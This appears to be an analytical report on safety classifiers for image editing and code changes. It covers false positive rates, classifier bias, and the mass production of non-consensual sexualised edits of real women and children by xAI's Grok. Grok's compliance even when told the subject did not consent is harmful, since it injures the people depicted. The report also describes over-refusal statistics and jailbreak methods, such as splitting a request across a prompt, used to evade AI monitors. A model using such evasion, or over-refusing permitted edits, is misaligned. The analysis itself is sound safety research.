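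To test Images 2.0, OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each result ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which pictures violated its policies. It then measured how many of the violating pictures each layer would have caught on its own. The test covered the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools such as web search before it draws.

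| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both layers | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The two layers missed largely different pictures. In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 and the prompt layer missed 156. If those misses had been unrelated, about 20 pictures would have escaped both layers, but 27 did. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and 58 escaped both. The prompt layer caught less than half of the violations in thinking mode, but it was still worth having because it caught 49 pictures that the image layer missed.

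Despite the lower percentages, thinking mode didn't let through a larger share of violations. Violations that escaped both layers made up about 0.8% of all images generated in thinking mode and 0.9% in standard mode. In thinking mode, the model turned many of the adversarial requests into harmless pictures, so only 6.7% of its images were violations, against 22% in standard mode. The violations that remained may have been harder to spot, which could explain the lower percentages.

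None of these figures is specific to edits. The prompts covered every category of forbidden picture that OpenAI tracks, and OpenAI gives no separate results for requests that came with an upload. The 96.1% also comes from two layers that judge the request and the result separately, so an edit would pass both if its request and result each looked innocent.

The test gives no false positive rate either, so a layer that blocked every picture would have scored 100%. Adding a layer can only increase the number of harmless requests a service blocks. If each of two layers wrongly blocks 2% of them, the pair will block between 2% and 4%. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that scale, a rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate could mean around 40 million more blocked pictures a week.

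OpenAI did report both kinds of error for Sora 2. Across six categories, the checks caught between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked between 0.9% and 5.4% of harmless ones. The self-harm category had the highest rate of both. OpenAI built this test from adversarial prompts too, so the rates for ordinary users may differ.

### Did the combined check help?

In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, users saw an unsafe image after 1.09% of adversarial prompts to Sunburst, the version intended for precise editing. The rate was 1.41% for Flare, the faster version, and 1.64% for Images 2.0. The drop from 1.64% to 1.09% was not statistically significant under McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts on which their outcomes differ. Unsafe images were rare with every model, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

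A significant drop wouldn't have shown that the combined check caused it, because OpenAI had also changed the image model and other safeguards. Two other differences between Images 2.0 and Sunburst were significant. The share of prompts that produced a safe picture rose from 75.2% to 77.0%, and the share that the safeguards blocked fell from 23.1% to 21.9%. This suggests that the new model drew fewer unsafe pictures.

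The closest thing to a result for edits is a mixed category that includes "image-based requests" along with religious satire, attempts to trick the model and compromising depictions of real people. The unsafe share in that category fell from 2.08% to 1.64%, which again was not significant. Comparing the two cards directly doesn't help, because Images 2.0 let through about 0.9% in the April test of its standard mode and 1.64% in the September one.

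To measure what the combined check contributes, OpenAI would have to run the same edits with the check on and off. The edits would need to include both harmless and harmful ones, ideally in pairs that share the same request, such as adding a vodka bottle to the image of the councillor and to the drinks advert.

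## False alarms caused by the unchanged part

A classifier that receives the whole picture can block an edit because of something that was already there. For example, it may stop a photographer from adding a vase to the background of a portrait because the sitter's shoulders are bare. Photoshop users have complained about blocks like this since 2023, although Adobe hasn't published enough about its filter to establish the cause.

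### The Generative Fill complaints

On 23 May 2023 a Photoshop user reported that Generative Fill had completed an ear on a woman's bunny costume but would not extend the picture downwards to show more of her stockinged legs. The thread, *P: Generated images violate user guidelines* (2023), drew 1,389 replies. That August, one user got the same warning while removing wrinkles from a backdrop, another while restoring the cropped top of a DJ's head, and a third while editing a photograph of a red wall.

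A user in *Generative Fill Guidelines and Censoring* (2023) made a rough comparison. Photoshop refused to replace a low-cut shirt in a family photograph with a different shirt, but when the user then opened a blank document and asked for a girl in a bikini walking on a beach, it generated the image.

On 10 November 2023 Adobe posted in the first thread that it had updated the service three days earlier, and that users should see fewer errors when working "on or near skin-tone areas" without breaking the rules. In Pete.Green (2023), *Updates to issues encountered while generating images (User Guidelines Violations)*, an Adobe community manager said the filters were now "less overly-sensitive" and asked for further reports.

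In *Photoshop version 26.0 and the Generative fill* (2024), a user complained that the new version rejected swimwear photos that older versions would still edit. By March 2025, one person replying to Pete.Green had reported 165 blocked images to Adobe, and another couldn't edit a picture of a shirtless man in jeans and braces.

Users made similar complaints in 2026. In February, LB Photography xoxo (2026) wrote in *Generative AI Restrictions on Portraits in Lightroom/Photoshop iPad* that they couldn't add a vase of flowers behind a model who was draped in a sheet with only her shoulders bare. Adobe referred to "false positives" in its reply and said users had no setting to adjust the filter. In April, a photographer wrote in the original thread that they couldn't extend the backdrop behind a model who was not nude.

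Complaints from 2023 and 2026 may have different causes because the software changed in between. Photoshop's beta version gained models from Google and Black Forest Labs in September 2025 (Adobe, *Photoshop Beta expands Generative Fill*, 2025). Adobe began retiring one of its own older models from Generative Fill in April 2026 (Bali, *Firefly Image 3 Retirement*, 2026). Adobe staff also told mengelmann that moderation rules differ between Adobe's Firefly models and its partners' models (*firefly created an image that violates its own user guidelines*, 2026).

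### What the complaints can establish

The threads show that the filter blocked permitted work often enough for Adobe to adjust it. They can't provide a false positive rate, because nobody counted the edits that went through and people whose edits worked had little reason to post.

Adobe's user guidelines say that it may review prompts, inputs and results, by machine or by hand (Adobe, 2026), but they don't say what the filter receives when it judges an edit. One user suggested, as a guess, that Photoshop scanned only the new layer if there was a prompt and the whole picture if there wasn't.

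A block near bare skin has at least three possible causes:

- The filter may have reacted to skin in the original photograph.
- It may have reacted to the prompt. Users reported that "explosion" and "drag strip" triggered warnings, in the second case from someone who wanted a racetrack behind a car.
- The model may have generated something forbidden. If it had added nudity while extending the stockinged legs, the filter would have been right to withhold the result, and the user would have seen the same warning.

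The red wall had no obviously sensitive surroundings, so the first cause is an unlikely explanation for that block.

Users' comparisons don't separate these causes. In *Generative AI - Tone down the censorship OMG* (2025), someone repaired the uneven colouring of a table but couldn't repair holes in a woman's stocking. The two edits differed in both their surroundings and what the model had to draw. A volunteer suggested copying just the area needed for the repair to a new layer and hiding the rest. If that works, the filter may have been reacting to the hidden part, but the model may also have drawn something different because it saw less of the picture. Adobe could tell which by running its filter on the withheld patches alone. If a patch passed but the full picture failed, the unchanged part would be responsible.

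Adobe gave a reason for the rejection in one case, described in *images not meeting guidelines* (White, 2025). White, a designer, uploaded a plain, single-colour silhouette of a person to guide Firefly, which rejected about five versions before accepting one with a solid blue background. Adobe staff told White that Firefly had flagged the silhouette as possible nudity, and that small changes such as background colour can affect the outcome. Because White uploaded the picture, generated content can't explain the rejection. But the case involved a guide picture, and Generative Fill may work differently.

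### The same edits on different pictures

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* because they gave editing services the same instructions with different pictures. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three asked the service to make the picture safer or blur sensitive details, and three had a harmful aim.

The study used 330 unsafe pictures in 11 categories, including violence and sexual content, and 330 safe pictures from the same categories. OpenAI's moderation service gave the safe ones an average score of about 0.001 out of 1. The study also used 200 everyday pictures unrelated to the risky themes. The table shows the share of harmless requests that Google's and OpenAI's services blocked.

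| Pictures and instructions | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday pictures, neutral or protective edits | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Safe pictures on risky themes, neutral or protective edits | 10.9% | 7.0% |
| Unsafe pictures, neutral edits | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Unsafe pictures, protective edits | 20.2% | 20.5% |

The second row averages the paper's results for neutral and protective edits. The paper's own over-refusal figures, 14.0% and 11.5%, also count protective edits to unsafe pictures. When a safe picture had a risky theme, Google was about three times as likely to block the edit, and OpenAI about ten times as likely. Google's 10.9% happens to be close to the 10% assumed for sensitive-looking pictures in the 100,000-edit example.

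These edits affected the whole picture instead of a masked area, and the test doesn't show whether the services rejected the upload or the result. The models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini, are no longer current.

Alibaba's hosted version of its Qwen editor blocked 12.0% of neutral edits to unsafe pictures and 1.5% of neutral edits to safe ones. When Yang and colleagues ran the model on their own machines, it returned a picture for every request, so the blocks probably came from the hosted service's checks rather than the model itself.

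The picture's effect depended heavily on the category. Across all nine instructions, OpenAI's service allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures in the sexual category but 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed 65.9% of edits to safe pictures and 68.1% of edits to unsafe ones, so the picture made almost no difference. If other services behave similarly, false alarms from the unchanged part will mostly involve skin and clothing, as they do in the Photoshop threads.

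### Whose pictures trigger false alarms

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three classifiers that detect "not safe for work" content. They used two collections of more than 11,000 pictures of people each, one gathered from the web with little filtering (GCC) and one of everyday scenes (MSCOCO). They treated every picture as safe, so every flag was a false positive. A control set of 11,685 pictures contained no people.

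| Classifier | Control pictures flagged | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 10 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 1 | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 131 | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The CLIP classifier flagged nearly one in five web pictures of women, compared with one in 150 pictures of men. Some of the web pictures may have been suggestive, but most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera.

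Leu and colleagues covered random parts of a picture and measured how the score changed to find out what triggered the flags. For CLIP-classifier, the most influential area was nearly always a face. In one picture, that area was a woman's face, even though the man beside her was wearing much less. CLIP-distance also flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

Flag rates also differed by skin tone and age. CLIP-classifier flagged 8.4% of GCC pictures of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of GCC pictures of darker-skinned people, although the sample had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. CLIP-distance flagged 9.1% of pictures of children, more than for any other age group. Many of the pictures of children that the classifiers flagged showed babies in nappies or without clothes.

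The audit tested unedited photographs, but its results should largely carry over to edits if the classifier has a full-result view, because a woman outside the mask then affects the score as much as one inside it. CLIP-distance, the safety checker supplied with the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, replaces a flagged picture with a black one, so a user who recoloured the curtains behind a baby could get a black image.

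These errors would also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose 100 women each make ten small background edits to a portrait, and CLIP-classifier flags portraits at its GCC rate. It would block about 185 of the 1,000 edits, nearly all of them on the same 18 or 19 portraits, because changing the background barely alters the score. The owners of those portraits could hardly use the editor. Retrying wouldn't help them much either, though it might clear a block caused by a chance feature of the generated patch.

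Later tests suggest that these problems extend beyond one collection of photographs. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artworks and found that two had significantly higher false positive rates for pictures of women than for pictures of men. Rates were highest for works made before the twentieth century. A museum extending the margin of an old painting could therefore get more false alarms than a photographer extending a photo.

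*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared the Stable Diffusion checker with human labels on 400 generated images. The checker agreed with the labels on 59.0% of the images, while the best of the three tools tested agreed on 89.2%. The choice of classifier therefore matters a great deal, but these figures don't show how often the checker blocked harmless images, because the disagreements include both false alarms and misses.

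### Harmless text around a request

For text, the closest evidence is an experiment in which She et al. added harmless Wikipedia extracts to requests. On harmful requests, an average of 11% of verdicts flipped, with a range of 3% to 24% across the five guard models. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on harmful requests but the lowest on harmless ones, so a model's stability on one kind of request does not reliably predict its stability on the other.

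The 1,569 harmless requests came from benchmarks of questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The extracts changed about 14% of the verdicts on these requests, mostly for the better. Out of every 1,000 requests, a model with the average rates would allow 94 it had wrongly blocked and block 46 it had previously allowed.

She and colleagues also tested guards that check a model's reply. This is more like judging an edit, because the guard assesses new text with older text in view. Adding the extracts flipped 8.4% of verdicts on replies to harmful requests. The researchers checked 200 flips by hand, including some on replies to harmless requests, and found that 63.5% were for the worse. About 46% went from "safe" to "unsafe", so the added text created new blocks almost as often as it removed old ones.

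None of this tests the text equivalent of the portrait example, such as correcting a comma in a murder scene. Refusals triggered by reading a code file are closer to that situation, and a later section covers them.

### When a provider may refuse the picture itself

If a provider's rules exclude a picture regardless of the edit, blocking a harmless edit to it isn't a false alarm. Yang and colleagues give arguments for and against allowing neutral edits to unsafe pictures. The harmful content already exists, and adjusting the brightness may add no new harm. But improving the quality of a sexual or hateful picture could help someone spread it.

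Such a rule also doesn't require the service to know what changed, so users can't get around it by uploading a doctored original.

The argument is strongest for child sexual abuse material. Adobe says it may report material that exploits minors to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The argument is also strong for intimate pictures shared without consent, since a better copy adds to the harm. But such a picture may look like any other nude, so the service needs other evidence, such as a complaint from the person shown.

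Refusing to edit pictures of lawful nudity or graphic injury is a business choice that harm alone doesn't justify. Adobe's rules forbid users to "create" explicit nudity or to glorify gore. Extending the canvas around a painted nude doesn't obviously create explicit nudity, and removing dust from a war photograph doesn't glorify gore. A company can still exclude such pictures, perhaps because it can't reliably tell an artist's model from the victim of a leak, but it should tell artists and newspapers before they pay for the tool. It should also consider an exception for protective edits. Google's and OpenAI's services blocked about a fifth of protective edits to unsafe pictures, which would include some requests to blur the unsafe content.

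The argument doesn't apply to material that the provider's rules allow. Many services allow swimwear, bare shoulders and stockings. Photoshop draws women in bikinis, so it is hard to defend refusing to generate a new shirt because the old one was low-cut. Adobe's references to false positives suggest that it sees at least some of these blocks as errors.

A ban on child sexual abuse material is justified, but it doesn't excuse false alarms on innocent pictures of children. A parent who brightens a photograph of a baby in the bath could be refused the edit and, if the check can lead to a report, also be reported. Leu and colleagues measured false positive rates for children using general classifiers, so their results don't show how often a specialised detector would make this mistake. The results do suggest that a provider shouldn't report a user because of a general nudity score.

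## Harm that the changed part alone does not show

Checking only the changed region would avoid most false alarms from bare skin or old wounds elsewhere in a picture, but it would miss some harmful edits. Suppose a user marks the pencil in someone's hand and asks for a lit cigarette. The generated patch shows a cigarette between two fingers, which many services allow. If the service forbids pictures of children smoking, the verdict depends on the person's face, which is outside the patch.

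### Where the missing evidence can be

In the pencil example, the deciding fact is outside the edited part of the picture. The surroundings can show whose body an edit alters, as with the colleague in the jumper, and roughly how old that person is. In the cigarette example, seeing the full result would be enough, because the rule forbids the finished picture regardless of the original.

Sometimes only the request shows that an edit is harmful. Suppose two users each ask to add a dent to a photograph of a car door, one for a repair shop's advert and the other for an insurance claim. Both could start with the same photograph and end with the same edited image, so a classifier would need to see the request to tell the fraud from the advert. But people planning fraud have good reason not to mention it, so checking the request will mainly catch the careless ones.

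Harm can also come from combining two things that are harmless apart. A generated sign reading "Closed by order of the health inspector" and a photo of a restaurant's front door are each ordinary, but adding the sign to the photo makes a false claim about the restaurant. Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Editing Intent Is Split* that dividing an edit's intent between a picture and a text makes safeguards less likely to detect it. A check that analyzes both together, like the combined analysis in OpenAI's Images 2.5, at least has access to the evidence.

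Evidence of harm can also be in earlier edits. Suppose a service allows small touch-ups to news photographs, and a user adds six distant figures to the back of a half-empty rally in each of thirty edits. Each edit is small, but together they add a fake crowd of 180, which a classifier can detect only if it sees the edit history or compares the latest version with the original.

### Sexualised edits of real people on X

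The largest documented case of this kind involved Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which owns the social network X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and the account posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children to undress them, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses.

Interest grew sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who founded xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times report *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). By 3 January, the account had posted a message about "lapses in safeguards", quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah,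 2026).

Several groups tried to measure how many sexualised images Grok generated. The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its staff checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, had an AI model score a random sample, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a third count, and the Guardian reported a fourth by a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin.

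| Who counted | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 of 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January | About 65% were sexualised, or 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images and 50,000 requests | 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing |
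| Trinity College Dublin researcher | About 500 posts | Nearly three quarters asked for non-consensual edits of real women or minors |

The figure for children is based on 101 images in the centre's sample. Researchers checked by hand the images the model had flagged as likely to show a child. Because the count is so small, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone.

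None of the three larger counts measures non-consensual edits. The centre counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing as sexualised. It did not take the prompts into account, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Its count of 3 million therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people Grok invented. In effect, the centre's model had only a full-result view, so it could not distinguish the two. The Dublin analysis covers what people asked for, but its sample is far too small to give a total.

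### What X changed and what testers found

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to paying subscribers. The number of images fell considerably, but The Star later reported that people without a subscription could still edit photographs. About a week after the first limit, X announced a broader one. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's X account would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. X also said Grok would stop generating pictures of real people in such clothing where those pictures are illegal.

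Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A filter aimed at particular garments could explain this, but so could other causes. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Reuters tested Grok twice after the announcement. Nine reporters submitted photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed, with invented stories about friends or colleagues who had not agreed to the edit. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in late January. In 31 of the 45 mid-January requests that Grok fulfilled, the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable,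 and in 17 they had said the image would be used to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed, and Reuters could not determine why the rate fell. The reporters did not request full nudity, so the tests do not show how Grok would have handled such requests.

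In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. A company can fix its editor and still leave the old pictures online, so hosting is a separate failure from generating.

The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) noted in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk.

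### Why the wording and the patch do not settle it

One of the Reuters requests was to show a friend's sister in a purple bikini. If the request had not mentioned the sister, a classifier could not use the request or the generated patch to distinguish this edit from one by the shopper trying on swimwear or the shop owner with the mannequin.

The service needs to know whether the picture shows a real person, whether that person is an adult and whether they consented. The rest of the photograph seldom shows whether they consented, but it helps with the other two questions. A classifier will still sometimes mistake a realistic drawing for a real person or a young-looking adult for a child.

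A classifier can use evidence about identity without knowing anyone's name. The Dublin researcher found users replying to women's self-portraits and asking Grok to remove the women's outer clothing. When one account posts a selfie and a different account asks for the edit, the mismatch suggests that the requester is not the person shown. This evidence is in X's records, not in the picture or the request. The check can fail, because someone could save the photograph and post it again from their own account, but it is easy to run and requires no face recognition.

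Grok failed differently in the Reuters tests. The reporters had written that the person did not consent, and Grok went ahead anyway. More context would not have helped, because the deciding fact was already in the request. Nor would it have helped the models that recognised a red traffic light and still called the crossing safe. But if a request contains no information about consent, better reasoning about the same words can't supply it.

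A service in that position can refuse to put any real person in revealing clothing, which is roughly the rule X adopted for Grok's public account. The service then doesn't need to know whether the person consented, but it also refuses the shopper's edit. With a record of consent, like the one OpenAI obtained through Sora 2's "cameo" feature, it could allow her edit and refuse the edit of the friend's sister.

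### What the EU now forbids

The EU's ban on "nudification" began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

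Anyone applying the ban on intimate images has to look beyond the changed region, because the same generated body is lawful on an invented person and unlawful on a real one who has not consented. According to the explanatory part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture falls outside this part of the ban, provided the edit doesn't increase the exposure of any intimate part or alter the nature of any sexual activity. A classifier needs the original as well as the finished picture to apply that exception.

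The ban does not cover realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. It would therefore generally not apply to an edit that puts a colleague in an ordinary bikini, though it could apply if the bikini were transparent. A service that wants to stop the ordinary bikini edit needs its own rule, and other laws may still apply.

For general-purpose editors, the ban applies if forbidden images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider must also account for foreseeable ways around those safeguards, so the next problem is partly legal.

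### Cropping, masking and shrinking

If a photograph is cropped at the neck, no classifier can estimate the person's age from the face. Masking part of the picture with a plain colour has much the same effect. Shrinking also removes evidence, but less obviously, because everything still seems to be there. Reducing a picture to a tenth of its width and height leaves one pixel for every hundred, so a face 200 pixels wide becomes 20 pixels wide. That may be enough to recognise it as a face but not to tell a child from an adult.

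Most people who crop or shrink an image are not hiding anything. They may want to remove a stranger from a holiday photograph or make a file upload faster. Services also remove evidence themselves, since a developer may crop to the mask to save computing time, and many image classifiers reduce every picture to a fixed size before examining it. A close crop loses the surroundings of an edit, while shrinking the whole picture loses fine detail.

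Missing evidence tends to lower a score. A classifier that detects signs of a child will give the same low score to a picture without a face as to a picture of an obvious adult. The picture without a face leaves the person's age uncertain, but a threshold on the score treats both pictures the same way.

This is also why users should not be able to choose which view the service checks. Suppose a service has three views, each of which catches 80% of harmful edits, and their misses are unrelated. How many harmful edits the service catches then depends on whether the user or the service decides which views count.

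| Rule | Harmful edits let through | Harmless edits blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The service picks one view in advance | 20% | 2% |
| The user can pick any view that passes | 49% | 2% or less |
| The edit must pass all three views | 0.8% | Up to 6% |

This example assumes that each view misses 20% of harmful edits, independently of the others, and has a 2% false positive rate. With a free choice of view, a harmful edit gets through if at least one of the three views misses it, which happens 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³). When the edit has to pass every view, it gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). In practice the views would often miss the same edits, so the three rules would differ less, but their order would stay the same.

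A service can unintentionally let users control what the classifier sees. This happens if it checks only the masked area whenever there is a mask, because the user draws the mask. It also happens if the service adds a margin that grows with the mask, or checks the whole picture only when the request mentions a person.

It is safer to set the rule for what the classifier sees beforehand, and to build that view from the files the service holds, including the picture it is about to deliver. The service can find the changed region by comparing the files and include a margin of its own choosing around it. It can't recover what a user removed before uploading, as with the town councillor's missing face, but it can treat the gap as uncertainty. For swimwear on a headless torso, the service might ask for the full photograph. Retailers often crop heads out of catalogue pictures, so refusing outright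 would block many of their edits.

### Reading a response together with its conversation

The clearest measurements of letting a classifier see several steps come from text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic used to stop its models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the model's response without the prompt. Together they caused about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

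Further testing in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found two weaknesses in this arrangement. An attacker could spread a harmful request through a long, otherwise ordinary prompt, so that its parts were combined only in the response. A response could also make no sense without the prompt. "Yes, but use twice as much of the second one" might be advice about a cake or about something dangerous, and a classifier that sees only the response can't tell which.

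The replacement, which Cunningham and colleagues call an exchange classifier, first reads the prompt alone. It then judges each new portion of the response as the model writes it, using the whole conversation so far as context. To make the comparison fair, they set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in the WildChat collection.

Human testers then looked for strategies that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a serious weakness if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one.

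| System | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and response | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Response checked with the conversation | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| The same view, checked in two stages | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half. Compute use rose by 50% because a larger model now ran on every response. Refusals on real traffic also roughly halved, so the wider view's added robustness did not come from blocking more ordinary users. Some of those refusals will have been correct, so the false positive rate was lower than the refusal rate.

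The robustness result is less certain than the table suggests. If the two systems were equally weak, the new one would account for two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time. The classifier that read the responses had also changed, from a small internal model to one based on Claude Haiku 3.5, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the wider view. But the time spent, like the counts, suggests that the new system is more robust. Four strategies worked on all eight questions under the old system, after an average of 27 hours of effort, while the only one that did so under the new system took 100 hours.

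The extra compute was temporary. Later versions still took the conversation as input, but they ran a low-compute check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on the small share of exchanges that looked suspicious. Newer models and more efficient software account for part of the reduction. In the final version, the first check reuses signals that the protected model has already computed while writing its response, and only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the second check. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

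These experiments tested written answers about weapons, so the size of the gain may not carry over to picture edits, but the reason for it should. In the rally example, six distant figures mean as little on their own as "use twice as much of the second one". An image service that processed the whole conversation could at least detect that this was the thirtieth such request. However, its input would be longer, and longer inputs badly lowered recall in some of the guard models described earlier.

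### What a longer history cannot reach

A service's history contains only what happened on that service, under an account it can recognise. Someone who makes ten edits from each of three accounts leaves three short histories. If they use three companies instead, each company has one of the histories and lacks the other two.

Splitting an edit among several services hides some kinds of harm better than others. If the finished picture itself breaks a rule, as with the child smoking, the service that makes the last edit can see the whole result. But if the harm lies in how the picture differs from the original, the last service receives a nearly complete fake and sees only a minor correction to it. With the invented crowd, it would see six people being added at the back of what looks like an ordinary crowd.

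Companies could share histories to close this gap, but the privacy risk would be high. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, so a month of that company's records alone would hold about 17 billion images, not counting uploads. Many would show people who never used the service and don't know that it has their photograph, and a leak could harm the people the safety check was meant to protect.

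The European Union's nudification law suggests that providers who control their systems could track and report misuse, as long as they comply with data protection law, which requires them to handle no more personal data than a purpose needs (data minimisation). *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's privacy regulators, advise online platforms not to store a user's age permanently just because they estimated it to protect minors, and warn against age checks that identify users unambiguously. The guidance covers a platform's users, not the people in their photographs, but an image check often lacks the same facts about the people shown, namely their age and identity.

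A service can keep an earlier check's conclusion about a picture instead of the picture itself. The conclusion takes up almost no space and reveals much less than the picture would. With Sora 2, for example, a sign that an upload might show a minor was enough to tighten the later checks. But the conclusion can cover only what the earlier check was looking for, so a check for minors would not record that the square had been half empty.

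## How much surrounding code is needed to judge a code change

A photograph usually contains much of the evidence about its own edit, but the code that makes a change safe or dangerous may be in a different file. Suppose a programmer adds three lines to a website that shows customers their invoices:

```diff
 def read_invoice(name):
     """Return the text of one invoice."""
+    path = "invoices/" + name
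+    with open(path) as file:
+        return file.read()
```

The new lines open a file in the "invoices" folder and return its text. Whether they are dangerous depends on where the name comes from. In one version of the website, the code that calls this function checks the name first:

```python
def show_invoice(user, name):
    if name not in invoices_of(user):
        return "Not found"
    return read_invoice(name)
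```

Customers of this website can open only their own invoices because two lines of code check each request. In a second version without those lines, a visitor could ask for `../passwords.txt`, where the two dots mean "the folder above", and the website would send them that file.

The three-line diff is identical in both versions. If `show_invoice` is in another file, neither a wider margin around the diff nor a before-and-after view of the edited file would include it. Scanners that report only newly introduced faults can't use novelty to tell the versions apart, because the lines are new in both. The classifier has to see the callers, which are all the places in the program that use the function. A large program may have dozens of callers, and a single one that skips the check is enough to expose the files.

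The edit to the caller can also be the dangerous one. If a programmer deletes the two-line check a year later, the diff shows the deletion, but the classifier has to see `read_invoice` to know what the check protected.

### How often one function is enough

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) measured how common this problem is in 81 papers on using machine learning to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. In 88% of the papers, the task was to decide whether a single function was vulnerable, given only that function.

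Risse and colleagues then took 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the functions and the changes that had supposedly repaired them. They found that 151 of the functions contained a vulnerability, and that none of these could be identified as vulnerable from the function's own code alone.

One of them divides the size of some data by the number of pieces the caller wants, and crashes if that number is zero. The flaw is real only if some caller can pass zero. When a programmer could fix a flaw in either the function or its caller, the researchers counted the function as the vulnerable one, so they would have blamed `read_invoice` in the second version of the website.

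They also tried the reverse with 90 functions labelled secure. For 82 of them, they could invent a reasonable surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable. These 82 may be safe where they are now, but a classifier can't establish that by reading them alone, just as it couldn't clear `read_invoice` without seeing the check.

In 40% to 47% of the vulnerable functions, depending on the dataset, the missing fact was about the values passed in, as with the invoice name. In another 43% to 52%, it was about a function that the vulnerable one called. The few remaining cases depended on shared settings, data type definitions or the computer running the program. If a developer can add only a little code to a classifier's input, the obvious candidates are the function's callers and the functions it calls.

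A diff often shows less than a whole function, so it will seldom be enough to settle this kind of question either. Risse and colleagues saw no reason to expect smaller units of code to avoid the problem, but didn't test this.

The sample was mostly C code with accidental flaws, and deliberate harm may be easier to recognise from a few lines. For example, a new line that sends a customer's saved passwords to an unknown server is suspicious whatever code calls it.

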